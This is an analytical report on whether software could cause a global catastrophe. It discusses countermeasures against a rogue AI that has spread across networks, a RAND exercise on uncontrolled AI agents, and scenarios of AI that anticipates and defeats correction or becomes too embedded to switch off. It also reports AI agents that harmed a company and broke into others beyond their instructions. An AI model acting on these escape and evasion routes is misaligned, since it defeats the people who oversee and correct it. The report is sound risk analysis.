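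A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. Its peak strength is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But the pulse from a single explosion is close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce its strength tenfold, and a data centre may have similar protection. The power grid is easier to damage, but people need it as well as the software. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

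A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the protocols that route traffic, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or disconnecting important cables and equipment. Any of these might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. They would also interrupt essential services, and some of the internet would probably keep working because it has so many alternative routes.

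*Specialised AI.* People could release simple programs, which the paper calls "digital vermin", that spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power. They could also release a more capable "hunter/killer" AI to seek out the rogue AI. This approach would be better targeted than the other two options, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people might lose control of the new programs too.

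Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that countries need to plan and coordinate beforehand. The physics of the pulse justifies fair confidence about the first option, but his conclusions about the other two are more tentative, and he describes the whole analysis as preliminary. He also assumes that the system has already spread everywhere, which makes every response look bad. Before that point, a government or company could use the less disruptive local measures that he set aside.

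### A week to find the culprit

RAND has also tested how officials might make such decisions. In 2025, it ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different participants, including current and former American officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second part was set a week later, when the government had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world.

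The participants wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants had to identify the attacker before committing to any of these plans.

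RAND wrote the week's delay into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't measure how long attribution would take. In the Hugging Face case, attribution took four days from the public disclosure, even though a company recognised its own agents and came forward. A hostile government would have reason to deny involvement, and a rogue AI might have no owner looking for it.

Participants found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups also wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. Private companies own many of these machines, and some are made abroad. Several participants suggested building physical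 off switches into them, though two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

The participants formed these opinions in two hours with no preparation, and some were analysts who had never held high office. The exercise is still useful evidence about the decision stage, because those who had held high office also found that they lacked a plan.

An organisation can get better evidence about itself from unannounced drills. When it plants faults to measure its diagnosis time, it can also record when staff notice the problem, decide to act and finish acting, and when the simulated harm stops. The slowest drills matter more than the average because a real emergency may begin at three in the morning on a public holiday. A team that usually responds in 10 minutes but takes two hours on a bad night should compare the two hours with the time to catastrophe. Some drills should also include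 a failure of the first countermeasure, as happened to OpenAI on 4 July.

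## Whether each condition is necessary

A condition is necessary if no software catastrophe can happen without it. To test one of Wood's five conditions, we can imagine a system that lacks it and ask whether that system could still cause millions of deaths. One coherent example, even an unlikely one, shows that the condition isn't necessary.

Real-world influence is clearly necessary, because a program that changes nothing outside its own computer can't kill anyone. It is less clear whether the other four conditions are necessary.

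### Payments, food and physical access

If the software that handles the world's card payments and bank transfers failed and nobody could restore it for months, shops couldn't take payment, wholesalers couldn't pay for deliveries, and food would stop reaching cities. This software isn't connected to any weapon, dam or chemical plant. If millions of people starved, it would be open to question whether the software had killed them without access to the physical means of harm.

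Whether access to a "physical mechanism" is necessary depends on what the phrase covers. If it covers only machines that hurt people when they operate, such as missiles and chemical valves, the payment software has no access to any, so access isn't necessary. If it also covers things that hurt people when they stop, such as food lorries and cold stores, the payment software has indirect access to them. This report uses the broader definition, which makes access necessary, but almost by definition, since millions of people can't die without some physical cause. Showing that software will never control weapons or dangerous plants would therefore rule out only part of what the condition covers.

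A payment failure alone would probably not kill millions. In 1970 an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. People kept paying by cheque, although nobody could cash the cheques until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans decided whose cheques to accept from what they knew of their customers. Shops in a large modern city know fewer of their customers, but a government could ration food or guarantee shops against losses.

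The software that plans lorry deliveries to shops would be harder to replace. In July 2021, ransomware spread through a supplier's software and disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed hundreds of shops. Customers could go to other chains, but that would be impossible if every chain's systems failed together. Even then, mass starvation would occur only if the failure lasted longer than people took to organise deliveries by hand.

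### Machines that work as designed

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a device that could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

The machine would be meant to deter attacks, so its owners would want everyone to know exactly how it worked. If five bombs then exploded because of an accident or a terrorist plot, the program would follow its specification and everyone would die. Opacity is therefore not necessary for a catastrophe. People might have failed to anticipate the explosions, but the software's response to them would be entirely predictable.

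Kahn did not recommend building the machine, and he considered its lack of human control a serious defect. The Soviet Union later built a partly similar system called Perimeter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them and destroy their means of giving orders. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

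Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because the officers still had to act. Public evidence about it is thin. The Archive thought it might have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and said that only Russian declassification could clarify its history. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) summarises later advice that the United States should try to make Russia less likely to activate the system, which the institute calls Dead Hand. Perimeter shows that one government deliberately automated much of the path to a nuclear launch, but it doesn't prove that a government would build a fully automatic doomsday machine.

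### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack. The faults involved no anticipation of what people would do, so these alarms are a good test of whether anticipation is necessary.

In the United States, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars. It sent its assessments to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine could take much less. After officials had checked a warning, the president might have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

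On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated Soviet attack. The U.S. Space Force says NORAD planned to use an off-line backup system. But the simulated missiles, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive, appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

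Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed such contradictions within a minute. Brown wrote that a conference of the command posts judged the attack false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

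Accounts differ on the extent of the alert. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had better information, but he had a reason to be reassuring.

A computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

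*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the alarm of 3 June 1980 from declassified documents, which conflict on some details.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2.27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
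| 2.31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference; a screen soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 2.49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
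| 2.58 | SAC ends its alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between command posts and did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce. The senators denied that the country had been close to nuclear war and said that people had corrected the machines' errors.

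Podvig is less reassured, because he sees no good reason why the alarm continued for half an hour or why a higher-level conference began 21 minutes after NORAD reported detecting nothing. Officers kept following their checklists and gave weight to random numbers on a screen despite having sensor data that contradicted them. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false missiles appeared again and SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. That alert took 17 minutes to end.

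During one of these alarms, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, tells the story in his memoir. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980.

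### Petrov's decision

The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a warning satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that the satellite received unusually strong reflections from high clouds, which the system misidentified as missile launches.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he describes a siren and a large red screen that read "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and the computers had already passed the alarm to the general staff. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, largely on a guess, though he knew the system had flaws. He also apparently reasoned that nobody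 would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Claims that Petrov saved the world are probably exaggerated. Several higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans seem to have called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. His judgement still removed one source of pressure on those above him, and he couldn't be sure what they would do.

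### Whether a false alarm could start a war

A false alarm could cause a global catastrophe if leaders believed it and launched their missiles. Anticipation is therefore not necessary.

But people caught all these false alarms, partly because the faults were simple. The failed chip couldn't produce matching signals from satellites and radars, but a system that anticipated the officers' checks might have. Stuxnet's makers did something similar when they prepared false readings for Iranian operators. Anticipation can therefore make a catastrophe much more likely without being necessary for one.

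The outcome also depended on timing and policy. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In autumn 1979, Odom, then on the White House staff, objected to a new option for launching American missiles before Soviet ones landed. The National Security Archive (2019) quotes his view that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this.

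Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They combined several possible routes to war. For each route *i*, they multiplied the yearly rate of alarms, *xᵢ*, by the probability of every further step needed, and then added the routes together:

*x* = Σ *xᵢ* × *pᵢ₁* × *pᵢ₂* × …

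The further steps include officials taking the alarm to the president and the president deciding to launch. The routes include ordinary false alarms, alarms that nobody resolves in time during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

If people take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the model gives a probability of e^(−*w*/*y*) that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out. With an average of two minutes to resolve an alarm and ten minutes to decide, the probability is less than 1 per cent. If a submarine near the coast leaves leaders only two minutes, the probability rises to 37 per cent.

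The June 2013 preprint, which differs in places from the published article, gives these yearly probabilities of a mistaken launch:

| | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the first interval is 350 times the lower end, so the range is more informative than the averages. The data on false alarms came from the United States between 1977 and 1983, and Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian procedures were similar. They had even less evidence about what leaders would do, since they knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

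For events that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases without a launch. With one such case, this gives an average launch probability of one in three, which mostly reflects the starting assumption. They acknowledged that some of their inputs were probably too high, but their model also leaves out many ways for a war to start. We can't tell from the model whether the yearly risk is nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

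The model is more useful for showing which factors matter. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median in the first column would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. This change would only give people more time to recognise a mistake; the warning software would be no more reliable.

The United States, Britain and France also committed in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are political statements rather than treaties with inspections, and they don't cover the information that the person making the decision relies on. People already controlled launch decisions in 1979 and 1980, when false information led crews to start bomber engines. As Podvig argues,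 having a person make the decision may help little if the surrounding procedures assume that an attack could come at any minute.

### Fifty plans at once

Software could also do without anticipation by pursuing fifty plans at once, as in Nikos Helios's comment on Wood's post. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each plan, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of stopping all fifty is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all fifty is only about 61 per cent.

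These figures may exaggerate the danger. The plans come from one system, so finding and disconnecting it early might stop many of them together. A plan that isn't stopped must also be capable of killing millions. But fifty emergencies at once would overstretch the defenders and make each plan harder to stop. Helios's main point holds either way, because the system can succeed without predicting anyone's response.

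### When people can't afford to stop

Speed may not be necessary. People have more chances to switch off a slow and visible system, but they may become so dependent on it that they no longer dare to. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a process in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, AI systems become very good at achieving measurable goals, such as reducing reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. Society gradually hands over more decisions to them and loses its ability to change course. In the second part of the scenario, society depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together.

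*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes a version driven by competition between companies. Companies automate their management because those that don't are slower and lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and people can't follow what they are doing. The companies gradually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, they are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.

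The early stages need not be fast or secret. If a country's food, power and hospitals can no longer run without the software, people could still switch it off, but doing so might itself cause a catastrophe by killing millions.

These stories show that such an outcome is possible but are weak evidence that it is likely. A slow process gives governments time to require manual backups, as they require banks to hold reserves. Without a requirement, a company has less reason to keep manual backups, because it pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others.

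The speed condition would be necessary if people's response time included the years in which they are unwilling to act, but only because it would then mean that people didn't stop the harm in time, which is true of every catastrophe. Software could then meet the condition however slowly it acted.

### Mackie's house fire

The concept of an INUS condition, which fitted Moore's Law, also helps to sort out these results. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. But without the short circuit, those two conditions wouldn't have started the fire. The short circuit was therefore an INUS condition, meaning a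 necessary part of one set of conditions that was sufficient for a fire, when other sets could also have caused one.

Let *A* be the short circuit, *B* the flammable material and *C* the absence of a sprinkler. If *D*, *E* and *F* make up another sufficient set, a fire starts when

(*A* and *B* and *C*) or (*D* and *E* and *F*) or …

Mackie adds that a part found in every sufficient set is necessary for the result. For example, if every possible house fire needs oxygen, removing the oxygen prevents them all, while repairing the wiring prevents only some.

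Influence and physical access, in the broad sense, are necessary for software to cause a global catastrophe, though access already implies influence. A failure of correction is also necessary, meaning that people don't stop the harm before it becomes catastrophic. A system may act before anyone can respond, as could happen if a false alarm left leaders only a few minutes. It may also predict and defeat people's attempts to stop it, start more plans than they can handle, or become too important to switch off.

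A system with more speed may therefore need less anticipation, and vice versa. Opacity contributes less directly, because people can switch off a system they don't understand. It makes correction more likely to fail by delaying detection or leading people to choose the wrong remedy, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the code that worked.

Three of Wood's five conditions aren't necessary unless we stretch their definitions, which undermines his claim that they are the minimum. The list also isn't minimal in Mackie's sense, which requires that every part of a sufficient set be needed for the set to produce the result. Kahn's doomsday machine could kill everyone without being opaque or calculating a response to anyone, so even if the five conditions are sufficient together, some systems could cause a catastrophe without meeting two of them. Wood's list is better understood as a description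 of software that would be especially hard to stop.

If some of the conditions are not necessary, the risk is harder to dismiss completely. Proving that software will always remain understandable, or will never develop a theory of mind, would rule out only some routes to catastrophe. Showing that intelligent software will choose to avoid harming people would not be enough either, because a system can create danger without making choices, as NORAD's faulty chip did. To rule out a catastrophe, a critic has to show either that no software system will have access to the means of harm on that scale, or that people will always stop the harm in time.

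## What the five conditions leave out

Wood's five conditions, even together, aren't sufficient for a global catastrophe. A system could meet all of them for decades without hurting anyone. For example, air-defence software might control thousands of missiles, sometimes surprise its operators, be able to predict how they would try to stop it, and react faster than they can, yet never fire. The conditions describe what a system can do, but none of them would make the system do it. They also leave out how far the harm would spread and whether people could repair the damage before millions died.

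### What sets off the harm

Harmful action can start in at least five ways:

- *A fault*, such as the Therac-25's overflowing counter.
- *A gap in the specification*, such as the missing exception for accidents in Kahn's doomsday machine.
- *An intruder*, such as the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant.
- *A malicious owner*, such as the makers of Stuxnet.
- *A harmful objective.* A system may do harm in pursuit of a goal even if harm isn't the goal, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done at Hugging Face.

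RAND's extinction scenarios and Baum's seven characteristics both include a harmful objective, but any one of the five causes could alone lead to a catastrophe that kills millions.

Sometimes no single fault or culprit is to blame for a catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks partly by how many people create them and what those people know. In a *latent* risk, many people do something harmful without realising it, as when builders used asbestos. In a *commons* risk, people know about the harm but carry on, because stopping alone would leave them worse off and achieve little. Critch's story of companies that automate their management to keep up with competitors is a commons risk in which each company's software might work exactly as its owner wants.

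### Whether software would refrain from harm

Wood's fourth claim for dismissers is that all such systems will decide by themselves to avoid doing people significant harm. One argument for it relies on moral realism, the view that some moral principles are true whatever anyone thinks of them:

1. Some moral principles are true independently of anyone's opinions.
2. Sufficiently intelligent software would discover them, much as it would discover truths of mathematics.
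3. Having discovered them, it would act on them.
4. The principles forbid serious harm to people.

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, conflicts with the third premise. Its defenders often draw on David Hume, who thought that reason can tell us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want it. A chess program that learned that chess was a waste of time would still play to win, unless something in its design connected that belief to its choice of moves.

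A Kantian realist can reply that moral knowledge is different, because anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a reason not to do it, and a fully rational being acts on its reasons. Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligent machines that even if the Kantian is right about full rationality, a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating. Such a system would be just as hard to stop even if the Kantian denied that it was fully rational.

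Wood grants the moral realist that software might find the true moral principles. He then asks how confident the critic is that the software would respect them, rather than disregard them in pursuit of something else, as many people do, and that they would protect all eight billion of us, rather than a small group kept in a kind of "zoo". Even if the software respected the principles, they might not protect everyone. If the true principle were to create as much happiness as possible, software that obeyed it perfectly might replace people with beings that were happier and needed less food. A realist who expects the principles to protect everyone alive today therefore needs an argument about their content as well as their existence.

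The argument also leaves out software too simple to discover moral truths, which might cause a catastrophe before anyone built the more intelligent kind. Good values could still help, since software that had them might refuse a malicious owner's orders.

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. It is a more practical basis for the critic's claim, but it can't support the word "all". Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals this way at little cost.

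### One flaw in many places

Wrecking a single plant would be a disaster for the people who live near it, but a global catastrophe has to harm far more people. Pathogens and nuclear weapons can harm that many people by themselves. Services such as power and water would have to collapse in many places at once, which is unlikely without a common cause.

Engineers use the term *common-mode failure* for many systems failing together because they share a component or a flaw. Suppose ten power companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a major failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the only cause of failure is a flaw in a program they all use, and it disables all ten at once, the chance is one in a hundred. Each company's record would look the same in both cases, so none of them could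 discover the danger by studying only its own failures.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied this reasoning to Microsoft. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and compared the result to a farm with only one crop. Keeping spare computers protects against random faults, but a spare with the same flaw will fall to the same attack. Protecting against an attack that spreads between machines requires different kinds of computer. Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society only by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as air traffic control, or by spreading uncontrollably. Governments can concentrate their defences around the few unique targets, but not around every home and office computer.

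A trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, though the association said the seven specialists had reached their conclusions independently. The report also exaggerates in places. It describes the worms Nimda and Slammer together as attacks on "millions" of Windows computers, but Slammer infected far fewer, because most Windows computers didn't run the software it exploited.

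Diversity also has drawbacks. A company with three operating systems needs staff who understand all three, and an intruder who only wants to get in somewhere has three sets of flaws to choose from. Diversity helps most when the danger is that everything will fail together, as it is here. Organizations can also get some of the benefit while keeping a common product, if its copies differ from one computer to another. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced Windows Vista would scramble its code. Programs would occupy different places in memory on different computers, so an attack that relied on a fixed location would often fail.

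### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. Attackers had broken into the company that made the program. The American and British governments later identified them as the Russian military. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, and it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, which worked even on patched computers. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but the attackers had no way to recover the files of victims who paid.

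By the next day it had reached at least 65 countries. Nobody knows how many machines it disabled. Microsoft's first count was about 12,500 in Ukraine, but the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk's chairman said this took ten days, during which employees worked by hand and shipping volumes fell by only about a fifth.

Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. Around 150 of its servers held copies of the records that controlled who could use its network. The copies were meant to back one another up, but NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Geer and colleagues had described this weakness, in which extra copies give no protection against an attack that can reach them all.

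The CrowdStrike outage began by accident. The company makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and on 19 July 2024 it sent customers a new data file. The file made the program look for a 21st item of data in a list of only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. A bug in an automatic checker had let the file through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. This small share caused so much disruption because it included many machines in airlines, banks and hospitals.

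CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. CrowdStrike said 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July.

Although NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine within each network and the CrowdStrike file didn't, both reached their first victims through updates that customers had chosen to trust. An update system can therefore spread harm worldwide even when nobody attacks it. It is also a good place to prevent harm. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases.

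### What past losses show

The best evidence for doubting that such events could become global catastrophes is how little they have cost. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 published cost estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, then chose one estimate for each event. The table gives the four most expensive events, along with NotPetya and CrowdStrike.

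| Event | Year | Published estimates ($ billion) | Chosen estimate in 2025 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | 30–37.1 | 73 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 4–38.5 | 72.8 |
| Klez | 2001 | 9–19.8 | 39.6 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7–15.5 | 32.3 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3–57 | 13 |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | 1–5.4 | 1.7 |

For NotPetya, he used the White House's figure of $10 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and rejected two extreme estimates from a single study. For CrowdStrike, he preferred an estimate from the analytics firm Cyence to the $5.4 billion calculated by its competitor Parametrix. The Parametrix figure was hard to reconcile with what insurers expected to pay.

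The chosen losses add up to about $356 billion, though the paper's own subtotals come to $378 billion. Either total is less than 4 per cent of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought would clearly make a *single* disaster a global catastrophe. Johansmeyer's *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024) puts the cost of natural disasters from 1998 to 2021 at about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times his total for cyber events at the time. Estimates of the cost of natural disasters in 2024 alone range from $318 billion, in Johansmeyer's *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025), to $635.8 billion, in Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026).

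Johansmeyer's explanation is that people can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack. In 2021 Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, which left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without electricity for more than a week. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, staff only had to close the circuit breakers to restore power. He therefore dismisses a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the cost of all past cyber catastrophes combined.

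Johansmeyer admits that his figures are rough. The four most expensive worms account for about 61 per cent of the total, and he relied on mi2g, a London security firm that critics accused of exaggerating, when choosing estimates for several of them. If mi2g's figures were too high, the real losses were even smaller, which supports the sceptic. But that would also weaken Johansmeyer's argument that cyber catastrophes have become much rarer and less severe since 1998, because part of the decline would disappear. His earlier article in The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, takes a different view of the events of 2023 and 2024, though it also calls them manageable.

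The larger problem is that when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, we can learn little about the worst that could happen from a quarter of a century of moderate ones. A list of tsunamis from the hundred years before 2004 would have given little warning of the one that December, which killed about 230,000 people, more than all the tsunamis on the list combined. The American Academy of Actuaries says in *the economic impact of extreme cyber risks* that WannaCry could have been far worse if it had spread a little faster or hit the core infrastructure of several sectors together, and that reliable information about truly extreme incidents is scarce.

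Johansmeyer's explanation also suggests that the pattern would fail if an attack damaged more than software. Software damage is easy to reverse when the hardware still works. If an attack destroyed thousands of transformers, the repairs would be much more like those after Ida, and deaths from a pathogen or a missile could not be reversed at all. The record also ends in 2024, before AI agents began breaking into companies without being told to.

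Ordinary malware and faulty updates have spread around the world many times, and societies with power, telephones and skilled technicians have recovered each time. No cyberattack has come anywhere near the tens of millions of deaths a nuclear war could cause, as *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the American research institute CSIS, points out. Given the evidence from hospitals, the paper overstates the case when it claims that no one has ever died from a cyberattack.

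### Recovering in time

Whether a worldwide failure becomes a catastrophe depends on how quickly people can recover from it. If a city has three days of stored water and engineers restore the pumps in two, the failure is mostly an inconvenience. If the repair takes three weeks, people have to survive for 18 days on whatever water others can bring them.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, break global catastrophe scenarios into three parts. First, something damages a *critical system*, meaning one whose failure could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Second, a *spread mechanism* carries the damage around the world. Finally, people fail to prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, the critical system is food production, sun-blocking dust spreads through the air, and people have no way to deflect the asteroid.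 They also describe a cyberattack that moves through critical systems at the speed of digital communication and disrupts hospitals, mines and power plants. They use it to illustrate how the parts fit together and don't estimate how likely it is.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild if it does. The probability of extinction is

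*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that a catastrophe starts, *g* the probability that it then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so it makes sense to work on whichever is cheapest to halve. A global catastrophe has already happened before the last step, so its probability is only *c* × *g*. Restoring power before millions die is therefore part of response in this scheme, and resilience comes too late to help.

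Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also distinguish harm that grows enormously in one step, through what they call leverage, from harm that cascades through many. The CrowdStrike file is an example of leverage, and a worm is an example of a cascade. Leverage leaves few chances to respond, but people can identify the critical step beforehand and guard it. A cascade leaves more chances, provided that it doesn't disable the response. For this reason, the researchers advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

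The same problem can affect whole industries. Telephone networks need electricity, and the engineers who restore electricity need telephones. After an ordinary regional disaster, help comes from outside, but a worldwide failure would leave every region short of specialists at the same time. Even regional help was poorly organised, according to RAND's *Rather Than Fearing 'Cyber 9/11,' Prepare for 'Cyber Katrina'* (2016). An American paramedic could then go to another state under an agreement that settled pay and liability, but no such agreement covered a programmer needed to restart a power grid.

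Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that recovery may become harder as technology advances. A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern one may depend on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers. If a system needs every one of *N* components, and component *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the probability that the system fails is

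1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a farm with three components has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping, and a farm with fifty has about a 39 per cent chance. The formula is accurate only if failures are independent and nothing can substitute for a failed component, so it overstates the danger for a farmer who can irrigate by hand.

Manheim's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The hypothesis requires three things. People can't return to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Failures are so rare that systems grow far too complex to replace before one occurs. And failures spread from system to system or come from a shared weakness.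 After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory.

The second requirement implies that moderate spending on reliability can make a large failure worse, because it prevents the small failures through which people learn that they depend on something. A company whose servers have never failed may stop keeping paper records, so it will be much worse off when they do fail. Companies also spend too little on preventing the largest failures, since a company can't lose more than it has, however much damage it does to others.

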